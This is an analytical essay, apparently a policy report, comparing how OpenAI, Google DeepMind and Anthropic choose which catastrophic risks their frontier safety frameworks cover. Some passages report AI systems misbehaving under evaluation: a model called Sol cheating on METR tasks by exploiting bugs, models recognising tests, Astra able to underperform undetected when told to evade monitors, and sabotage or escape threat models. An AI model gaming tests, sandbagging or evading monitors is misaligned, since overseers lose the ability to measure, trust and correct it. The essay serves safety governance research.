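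The argument that a company can make no meaningful promise about a danger it cannot measure is weaker, because the company can attach duties to facts that are easier to observe. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for example, uses "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. That capacity is hard to measure, but a company can check how much access it has given its own models. It can also promise a procedure, such as publishing a risk analysis for every model more capable than the last.

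A measurability test also affects where a company puts its effort. For the Tracked Categories, OpenAI publishes evaluation results for major deployments and may bring in outside testers. The least understood dangers get fewer commitments. Giving a danger low priority can keep it off the tracked list, because nobody builds the evaluation needed to add it. OpenAI's promise to invest in measurement is meant to prevent this, but it has no deadline, so outsiders cannot tell slow progress from neglect.

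However, a poorly understood danger may be small. A threshold based on a bad proxy could halt harmless work or reassure people about a dangerous model. That is a good reason to wait before setting a precise threshold, but a much weaker reason to have no binding duties at all, especially when the company already considers severe harm possible.

### When the tests for a covered risk weaken

A risk can also become harder to measure after a company has set a threshold for it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But the company acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from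 models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

Anthropic had prepared for this uncertainty. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published a version of the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it made the concession. Anthropic still had to judge whether the new model was clearly more capable than the old one, but that is easier than judging whether a model can replace a junior researcher. This let the company examine the risk of sabotage before resolving the doubt about AI R&D-4.

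Anthropic's current policy relies on judgement more openly. In version 3.4, the company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, and acknowledges that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic can therefore keep a threshold when its tests are imperfect, but it is harder for outsiders to show that the company has misapplied that threshold.

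Measurability also affects what Anthropic tests first. Its threshold for automated research covers fields, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic focuses its evaluations on AI research, partly because capabilities there are "more tractable to assess" than those in the other fields.

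Besides ease of assessment, Anthropic gives two reasons for starting with AI research. It says that AI research probably suits the strengths of current models, and that automating it could make all the other threats develop very quickly. These would be good reasons even if AI research were hard to assess. But this choice means that Anthropic's evaluations focus on AI research, while the threshold also covers automated weapons research. As a possible compromise, Anthropic suggests adding earlier or "easier-to-measure" thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

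OpenAI had similar trouble with AI self-improvement. METR tested Sol on software tasks to estimate the longest task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete by itself. Sol "cheated" unusually often by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task did not allow. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so METR did not consider it a robust measurement. According to OpenAI's summary, METR used other evaluation results and incident reports from the company to judge that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

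OpenAI's self-improvement tests only indirectly measured the capabilities described in its thresholds. In one, Sol tried to speed up the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. It did substantially better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI noted that this did not demonstrate an ability to design and operate training runs at frontier scale. In another, Sol had to find the causes of failures in real internal research, and it solved only some of the difficult problems. OpenAI concluded that Sol had not reached the High threshold. That conclusion is reasonable given the evidence, but no single test could have established it.

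### Models that recognise tests

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. Awareness alone does not invalidate a test, because the model may perform as it otherwise would. But if it deliberately performs worse, testers cannot infer from a low score that it lacks the ability, and OpenAI relies on that inference to conclude that a model has not reached a threshold. If the model behaves better than usual because it recognises a test, testers can infer little from its good behaviour about how it will act in ordinary use.

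Measured rates of models' awareness that they are being tested vary widely. UK AISI detected it in 3.2 per cent of Sol's unprompted sabotage tests and 9 per cent of the tests in which sabotage had already begun. In 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from Astra, a later and more capable model, at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests and settings, so they do not establish a trend.

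A low rate of expressed test awareness is also ambiguous. Apollo's figures for Sol and GPT-5.5 count only what the models put into words, and OpenAI acknowledges that a lower rate could mean either that a model recognises fewer tests or that its awareness has become less visible. One of Apollo's sandbagging assessments gives some reassurance about Sol, which was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70 per cent of samples. A model that misunderstands what testers want to measure will find it harder to hide the relevant ability.

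The evidence on Astra is more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. In a passage quoted by Transformer, a publication that covers AI, OpenAI wrote that if the model covertly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it does so without being told to.

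People who have studied the results disagree about how reassuring that distinction is. Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was underperforming on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* counters that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. More tests of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement if Astra can recognise them as tests.

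These findings make OpenAI's planned response to sandbagging difficult to carry out. If testers cannot detect or overcome underperformance, they can only assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability, and OpenAI does not explain how to calculate one. This matters less for Astra's cybersecurity rating, which OpenAI has already set at the highest level. Hidden ability is a bigger problem in domains where low scores justify a lower rating.

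### Whether a risk should leave the list when its tests fail

Taken literally, OpenAI's criteria would allow it to move a capability from the Tracked Categories to the Research Categories at a periodic review if the capability's evaluations no longer measured the danger. OpenAI could instead keep tracking the capability by arguing that it can still build a better evaluation, since the criteria do not require the current one to work.

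Dropping the category would often be perverse, because tests tend to become less useful as models improve. OpenAI published MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, in 2024. For the 2026 version, it replaced tasks that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and others that revealed little. When a test stops working because models have become too good at it, the company has more reason to keep its safeguards. If the results are unreliable because a model may be cheating or sandbagging, the company has lost evidence of safety, which is no reason to relax them either.

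A company has a stronger case for removing a risk from its framework when researchers discover that the ability they were measuring never had much to do with the harm. That means the threat model was wrong, and the company should correct it or drop the risk. A test that no longer gives useful results is only a problem with the evidence and doesn't show that the threat model was wrong.

OpenAI's practice is more cautious than its criteria require if read literally. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Inconclusive tests then lead to stronger safeguards. It can therefore be reasonable to require that a risk be measurable before adding it to the list, but a mistake to remove it because it can no longer be measured.

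If companies treat a threshold as crossed whenever they are uncertain, and they can rarely rule out High, every new model will be treated as High and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them. Under the same rule, OpenAI might have to halt development at Critical simply because its evaluations were poor. Anthropic's sabotage reports are a more proportionate response to early doubts, since they require the company to examine the risk without assuming the worst.

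OpenAI's approach is also inconsistent. It tracks AI self-improvement, using judgement when its tests are inconclusive, but does not track Autonomous Replication and Adaptation because the threat model for it is immature. If judgement is good enough to apply an existing threshold, it could also support a provisional one for a Research Category. OpenAI has already partly done this in its Frontier Governance Framework, which has three risk tiers for loss of control even though the company calls most of this work "exploratory". The middle tier includes the ability to reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so a model's ability to defeat tests counts there as evidence of danger.

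## Google DeepMind: working back from paths to severe harm

Google DeepMind works back from severe harm, as it did in 2024, and publishes no list of tests that a risk domain must pass. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first identifies "the main foreseeable paths" through which a model could lead to such harm. It then sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) at "the minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to do so.

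That text is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's public list in late July. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again used CCLs, along with the lower levels that version 3.1 introduced.

Google DeepMind accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels because, it reasons, such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a disaster. This follows only if each level really is "minimal". If an attacker could cause the same harm with less help, a model below the level could still be dangerous. The reasoning also covers only the paths that the company has foreseen, so Mowshowitz's objection to lists of named risks applies here too.

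### From a path to a level: cyber attacks

The method is easiest to follow in version 1.0, from May 2024, because Google DeepMind gave a rationale for every level. For cybersecurity, it described two paths to harm.

On one path, an amateur attacks a high-impact target such as critical national infrastructure. Severe attacks of this kind had required expertise and effort at every stage, which kept amateurs out. Google DeepMind expected that models with better writing, programming and tool use could help amateurs through the difficult stages. It therefore set a CCL at the point where a model could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks.

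On the other path, someone attacks many poorly defended organisations. People with limited expertise could already do this, so a model that helps one more amateur adds little. The time each attack takes limits how many attacks a person can carry out. A model that can do the whole job by itself removes that limit, so one person can attack at scale. Google DeepMind therefore set a second CCL at the point where a model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on such organisations.

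The company later changed both levels. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) assumed fairly well-resourced attackers instead of amateurs on the first path, and set the level at help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped the automation level and defined the remaining one as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation.

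Under the 2024 wording, testers can observe, at least in a simulation, whether amateurs who have the model succeed where other amateurs fail. The current wording instead describes a consequence in the world, which testers have to estimate. Google DeepMind had admitted in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its levels would translate into real harm. Now that the definition includes the harm, any model that reaches the level is dangerous, but it is harder to tell whether a model has reached it. It is also harder for outsiders to retrace the path to harm. For example, the current level for chemical and biological weapons depends on "reference scenarios" that the framework does not describe.

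### How the list of domains changed

Google DeepMind has to choose a domain before the method can produce levels within it. It has changed its list of domains in every version of the framework since the first. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "AI research" refers to what the company calls machine learning research and development.

| Version | Domains | Changes | Reasons the company gave |
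|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | First list | Initial research suggested that future models were most likely to pose risks in these areas |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, AI research, and an exploratory section on deceptive alignment | Widened biosecurity to CBRN, removed autonomy, added deceptive alignment | None for CBRN; the new section covered most of the autonomy risk; the field should prepare for deceptive alignment |
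| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, and an exploratory section on misalignment | Added manipulation, moved AI research out of the misuse section | The company had done research on manipulation; automated AI research also raises misalignment risks |
| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Merged the last two | None |

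The removal of autonomy is the most revealing change because it is the only time the company has explained why it dropped a domain. In version 1.0, the autonomy level described a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind said that such a model, if misused, could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks". Nine months later, it said that, based on its threat models for misuse, autonomy required no heightened deployment safeguards and only a modest level of security. It did not publish the analysis behind this change.

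This reason concerns the company's response more than the size of the danger. A threshold serves little purpose if crossing it would not change what a developer does. That could be a useful criterion for selecting risks, but Google DeepMind has never stated it as a general rule. The company also gave a simpler explanation, that another section now covered most of the risk.

Google DeepMind chose its misuse domains because it believed severe harm was most likely to arise there. It included deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control, for a different reason. In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company said that it did not yet know how likely the relevant capabilities were to arise, but thought it important for the field to prepare. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that the company did not make likelihood a condition for every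 risk it included.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Flynn and colleagues wrote that the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. That research explains why Google DeepMind could write a threshold for manipulation, much as OpenAI's "measurable" test might, but not why manipulation belongs in the framework alongside biological weapons.

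Google DeepMind also used the word "exploratory" inconsistently in version 3.0. It left misalignment out of its count of identified domains because its approach to misalignment was exploratory. It also called its manipulation level exploratory, but it counted manipulation as a full domain and applied its rules for acceptable risk to manipulation and not to misalignment.

Google DeepMind's treatment of AI research changed more gradually. In the first two versions, the company worried that hostile actors would use a capable model to build other powerful AI systems. In version 3.0, it added that such a model might act without being directed to, and that developers would probably build it into their own research. A model could therefore do harm without being released, so the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use.

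This shift probably explains the merger in version 3.1, for which the company gives no reason in its change log. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new version, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) presumed that the two risks had similar threat models and needed similar safeguards. This is the researcher's own view, and GovAI takes no official position.

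### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are thresholds for "significant but not severe" harms that Google DeepMind wants to manage in their own right. Its separate "alert thresholds" warn that a model may reach a CCL before the next assessment. TCLs are unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories.

So far there are two, one covering CBRN threats and the other covering a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation, which might let it undermine human control. Google DeepMind says it may add more as its threat modelling develops.

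When a model reaches a CCL or a TCL, the company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body has to accept that risk before external release. At a CCL, but not at a TCL, the company also prepares a safety case for the severe risk, recommends a specific level of security, and aims to inform governments if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

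The response to a model therefore depends on whether the harm it could cause is significant or severe, but Google DeepMind defines neither word, even in its new glossary. The CBRN TCL and CCL both concern help for "low to medium resourced actors" in the company's reference scenarios. The GovAI researcher notes that they differ only in the level of harm and asks the company to explain the distinction. Version 2.0 was more concrete because its CBRN level referred to a "mass casualty event".

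Even a numerical threshold for severe harm would leave some doubt, because the CCL refers to "expected harm". Suppose severe harm began at 1,000 deaths, and a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one percentage point. The model would cause an average of 100 extra deaths a year. It would fall short of the CCL if the average has to be severe, but would reach it if any material increase in the chance of a severe attack is enough.

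In practice, the company has leaned towards caution. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the CCLs for cyber attacks and biological information, so it put safeguards in place. But this was a choice about one model, and the framework's text would have allowed a less cautious reading.

The lack of a TCL for cyber attacks is also odd. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 had a separate level for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. If the company dropped that level because such attacks would usually cause less than severe harm, it could have made the level a TCL, since TCLs are for that sort of harm. The GovAI researcher still welcomes TCLs, because earlier versions tied most safeguard requirements to severe harm.

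### What the method shares with OpenAI's tests

Two of OpenAI's five tests have clear counterparts in Google DeepMind's framework. Both companies look for severe harm, although only OpenAI gives figures for it. Google DeepMind also measures the additional harm from misuse against "a baseline without generative AI", which resembles OpenAI's requirement that a harm be net new. In addition, Google DeepMind's requirement of a foreseeable path to harm partly overlaps with OpenAI's "plausible" test.

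OpenAI applies these ideas in its tests for whether to track a capability at all, whereas Google DeepMind includes severity and the baseline in its definitions of levels for domains it has already chosen.

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind measured help with CBRN attacks against a world without generative AI, but help with high-impact cyber attacks against the AI tools of 2024. Since version 3.0, it has used a world without generative AI as the baseline for every misuse level.

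However, the company may use a second baseline when it decides whether to release the model. Among other factors, it may consider what other publicly available models can do. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The company may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches the protection of comparable models. A model can therefore reach a CCL because it is far more dangerous than having no AI, yet be released with lighter safeguards because competing models are almost as dangerous. The argument is reasonable for one release, but if every developer relies on it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

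### Speed and society's response

OpenAI excludes harms that are both gradual and repairable. Google DeepMind has no such condition for its domains, but it considers similar questions when it decides how well developers should protect a model from theft.

Google DeepMind's recommendations use security levels from RAND, a research organisation, with higher numbers for stronger protection. The company added level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It gives a short rationale for each recommendation.

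| CCL | Recommended security | Reason for strong protection | Reason against going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build | The actors whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber attack | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated cyber defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
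| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | None | The harm develops more slowly, and social defences are viable |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, with possibly lasting effects on society's ability to adapt | The acceleration will come from whole systems and workflows, so the model alone is worth less |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | The result could be catastrophic if nobody can defend against rapidly improving AI | None; the company accepts that the costs to innovation may be substantial |

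Society's ability to respond matters because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot control how people use that copy, so other defences have to limit the damage. For cyber attacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind expects those defences to work well enough that stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation.

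Google DeepMind differs most sharply from OpenAI in its rationale for covering manipulation. A risk would fail OpenAI's last test if its harm were slow and social defences against it were workable. Google DeepMind accepts that both are true of manipulation but covers it anyway. It tests models for manipulative ability, and a model that reaches the specified level needs safeguards and a safety case before external release. Google DeepMind treats the slower pace of the harm only as a reason against expensive security.

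These rationales do not fully determine the level, however. All three misuse domains receive level 2+, even though the company considers some CBRN threats hard to defend against and is more optimistic about defenses against cyber attacks and manipulation. It keeps CBRN at that level because the likely attackers have limited resources. That reason is weaker than it looks, because a novice could use a model that a more capable thief had stolen and published.

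Google DeepMind also raised all three domains from level 2 to 2+ in April 2026, without changing its rationales for cyber attacks and manipulation. In its change log, the company attributes the increase to the threat from insiders and non-state actors. Speed and society's response therefore explain why it did not choose level 3 or 4, but not why it chose 2+ over 2.

Keeping these questions out of the choice of domains makes wrong answers to them less serious, which matters because nobody knows exactly how fast a new kind of harm will develop or how well institutions will cope. If Google DeepMind is too optimistic about manipulation, it will have recommended too little security, but it will still have a threshold and a reason to test for the danger. A developer that made the same mistake under OpenAI's criteria might have no threshold and no reason to test.

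A drawback of this approach is that a domain can stay on the list with little support. The company says its manipulation level may change substantially. The security decision is also risky because a developer cannot recall a stolen model if social defences turn out to be weaker than it expected.

### Whether "early research" could exclude anything

Google DeepMind says it chose its domains because, "based on early research", they are where serious risks "may be most likely to arise from future models". Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses almost the same words. In principle, this is a selection criterion because it could exclude less likely risks.

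In practice, outsiders cannot apply the "most likely" criterion. It implies a ranking, but the company does not say how likely a risk must be to make the list, or which risks came just below the chosen ones. The company says it considers a wide range of risks, drawing on its internal risk taxonomies, its own experts and outside research, but the framework does not include the taxonomies or identify the research that settled the choice.

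Version 3.1 provides a small test of how much the criterion affects which domains the company covers. The company previously looked for domains where severe risks were most likely. It now looks for those where "significant or severe" risks are most likely, which is a lower bar. It added no domains and didn't explain why, though one would expect either a new domain or an explanation of why none qualified. The same areas may well rank highest under both criteria, but readers can't check this.

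Large-scale fraud illustrates the difference from OpenAI's approach. An outsider can point to the OpenAI test that fraud probably fails, and OpenAI would have to dispute the facts or the wording. Google DeepMind does not exclude harms for being slow, and it is easy to foresee how cloned voices and automated conversations could lead to large losses. The company may have left fraud out because it considers the harm too small, thinks it unlikely, or believes its other policies cover it, but it doesn't say which.

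In a mostly favourable review, the GovAI researcher briefly makes a related criticism, that the company could better justify the TCLs and CCLs it has chosen. The criticism applies more strongly to the domains, which Google DeepMind lists without explaining how it chose them, than to the levels, for which it at least describes a method. The list may still be sound, and Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, calls it "highly reasonable".

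## Anthropic: catastrophic risks set out as capability thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy centers on a table of four thresholds, and most of the company's reasons for covering a danger are in the description of its threshold. The policy has no counterpart to OpenAI's five tests. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in mid-November, when Zinner (2026) examined it in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* for the newsletter Future Shock.

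Anthropic gives its criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess in a separate document, the Risk Report on the dangers of its models, which the policy requires it to publish every three to six months. Each report must cover at least the dangers in the policy's table, so Anthropic can use the criteria to add dangers but not to remove any. The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and has an appendix on threat model criteria. It also gives the company's view of how likely and how large the harm from each danger would be, which the policy's table mostly omits.

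### What counts as catastrophic

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its plain sense, not as any statute defines it. The company addresses specific legal thresholds in a separate compliance document to keep the policy focused on its most central measures.

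Anthropic's definition contains no figures, but its threshold appears to be higher than OpenAI's. Fraud that cost victims hundreds of billions of dollars over several years might reach OpenAI's figure for severe harm, but it would not threaten human survival and would probably not destabilise global systems. Anthropic could therefore exclude fraud because the harm is too small, without considering how quickly it develops or whether anyone could repair it.

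Middle cases are harder to classify. A cyber attack that cut off a large country's electricity for a month would be a disaster, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it destabilised "global systems". Anthropic's first threshold raises the same doubt, since it covers chemical weapons made by people with an undergraduate science degree, and most such attacks would be local. Anthropic limits the threshold to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", but deciding which weapons qualify depends on the same definition of catastrophic.

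Anthropic's only concrete benchmark is COVID-19, which it uses for novel weapons. In February, Anthropic described the concern as damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. By July, a weapon qualified if its consequences could be comparable to those of the pandemic. The lower threshold covers more weapons, although the domain and the general definition stayed the same.

### Why these four dangers

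Anthropic implies that it covers known chemical and biological weapons because many people might use a model to make them. When it changed its security rules in May 2025, it explained that this threat involves large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than by stealing the model.

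Anthropic is more explicit about novel weapons, saying that scarce human expertise "is currently the primary barrier" to developing them. The threshold therefore describes a model that could stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic's baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

This reason depends on a factual claim that could be wrong. If the main obstacle were production equipment, or a shortage of groups that want such a weapon, a model that replaced the experts would add less danger than Anthropic expects. The policy includes no evidence for the claim, and in February the company called this an "inherently uncertain threat model". Yet Anthropic rated this risk the highest of the four, as low with substantial uncertainty, and rated the others very low. OpenAI keeps some capabilities off its tracked list because their threat models are immature, but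 Anthropic evidently does not treat uncertainty as a reason to leave a danger out.

The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers acts that may not hurt anyone directly. For example, a model that an AI company relies on might alter the results of safety research. Anthropic's concern is sabotage that leaves the odds of a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" higher. It adds that irreversible sabotage would usually have to go unnoticed, presumably because researchers who discover a falsified experiment can run it again.

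In February, Anthropic used a rough calculation to show why sabotage belongs beside weapons of mass destruction among the risks it covers. It prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 50 per cent of its original value. If a catastrophe has probability *p* and would do harm *H*, its expected harm is *pH*. Sabotage that raises the probability to 1.5*p* adds 0.5*pH*, half the original expected harm.

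That figure assumes the sabotage takes place. If the chance of sabotage were one in ten, the added expected harm would be 0.05*pH*. Anthropic considers likelihood separately and ties it to how people use the models. It thinks such an impact is very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review their output, but "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

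Another reason Anthropic prioritizes sabotage is that working on it early provides experience with problems the company expects to face with other risks. This reason is unrelated to the size of the harm and resembles Google DeepMind's reason for including deceptive alignment.

OpenAI keeps a similar danger, Undermining Safeguards, in its Research Categories, probably because it causes harm only indirectly. Anthropic counts a danger's effect on other risks as part of its harm, so it treats this indirect harm as a reason to set a threshold.

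Automated research is on the list partly because, as already described, it could make every other threat develop faster. In February, Anthropic added two accounts of how it might lead to catastrophe. If AI systems pursue dangerous goals, fast research could help them cause the harm themselves. If people stay in control, the acceleration could still upset the balance of power within and between nations. This could happen if a company or government got far ahead of everyone else, even without a terrorist or a disobedient model. A permanent shift of power would not meet OpenAI's severity bar by itself, but it could qualify as destabilisation under Anthropic's definition.

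Two of Anthropic's four thresholds therefore concern weapons, while sabotage and automated research are included largely because they make other catastrophes more likely or bring them closer. The same reasoning could justify a cyber threshold, since a model skilled at cyber attacks might help thieves steal another developer's model and remove its safeguards, which would also increase the risk from weapons. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy why this isn't enough to justify one. In a framework for legislation on its website, Anthropic does include offensive cyber operations, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

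### How the list changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help. Anthropic later described this requirement as an attempt to "establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reduced the replication threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. The company had concluded that replication, at the level it first considered, did not need its ASL-3 protections. Google DeepMind gave a similar reason four months later when it removed autonomy from its framework.

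Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's reasons were that rapid, unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and that automation of AI research might be an early sign of automation in other fields. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 with two changes to the list:

- A new threshold covered help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for state programmes with moderate resources.
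- Anthropic split the AI research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 was the ability to accelerate AI progress dramatically.

Anthropic also promised in version 2.1 to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, which gave outsiders a definite occasion to expect a review. In the current policy, Anthropic makes no equivalent promise and says only that it expects the recommendations in its table to change as it learns more.

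The largest revision came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In GovAI's analysis of it, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report that Anthropic added sabotage, divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones, and replaced the two AI research thresholds with one at the level of the old AI R&D-5. They also report that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and deleted its references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category but had been under "active assessment".

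Anthropic removed the AI R&D-4 threshold two weeks after acknowledging that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. The removal also ended the company's duty to explain how it had mitigated the risks of a model reaching that threshold.

A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic moved these dangers under its new sabotage threshold. According to the May 2025 changelog, the threat models behind AI R&D-4 mostly involved AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company. The new threshold covers that danger directly, and it depends on how much access a model has and how heavily it is relied on, as well as on its abilities. Autonomous replication also returned as part of sabotage, because Anthropic's February sabotage assessment lists a model's escape and independent operation as one of eight pathways. Anthropic therefore kept both dangers but weakened its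 duty on one of them. Under the new policy, making a strong argument that models will not commit sabotage is a recommendation to the industry, which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

There is no similar explanation for the removal of nuclear and radiological risks. Williams and Freund found none in the new policy and suggested that Anthropic may now think these risks, and cyber operations, unlikely to result in catastrophic harm. Since a nuclear war would meet almost any definition of catastrophe, for nuclear weapons this would have to mean that AI models add little to the danger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the company's core threat models left out cyber attack, although he understood the argument that it was not catastrophic enough by itself.

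Anthropic explained why it had restructured the policy when it announced version 3.0. It said it was in a "zone of ambiguity", especially over biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time the studies ended. Anthropic also said that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards the old policy envisaged for later models.

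These are reasons for changing what happens at a threshold, and they do not bear on which dangers should have one. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would continue to "comprehensively map the risks" that the whole industry needs to address, and a map for that purpose should cover a wide range of risks. The policy is narrower, because the company wants it to focus on the risks it prioritises most. A reader who took the table for the full map would conclude that Anthropic sees no need for industry-wide action on cyber attacks, which its own proposal for legislation contradicts.

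### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

For each threshold, the policy describes both the plan that Anthropic intends to carry out regardless of what its competitors do and the recommendations that it will not commit to following alone.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, such as automatic filters, vetting of exempted users and controls against theft | Make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
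| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, identify the most worrying pathways and advise policymakers on them | Make the argument hold for well-resourced attackers too, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out irreversible sabotage of the kind described above |
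| Automated research in key domains | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment systematically and improve its search for jailbreaks | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation for known weapons and misaligned AI but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons, and for automated research it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. The gap between what it promises and what it thinks necessary is therefore widest for novel weapons, which could do the most damage, and automated research, which could accelerate everything else.

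Even when Anthropic does not commit to the recommended safeguards for a threshold, it must still report on the risk. In each Risk Report, it must estimate the risk that remains after its precautions, discuss whether it has crossed the threshold, and say, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

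Anthropic calls a model that crosses the automated research threshold "highly capable", and three of its commitments depend on that term. If the company cuts so much from the public version of a Risk Report on such a model that readers can't judge its conclusions, the report needs an outside review. The other two commitments are promises to delay development. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with competitors that can't make that argument.

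Separating the list from the duties lets Anthropic name a danger that it does not know how to contain, and say openly that it falls short. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The old policy would have created a similar incentive not to add thresholds.

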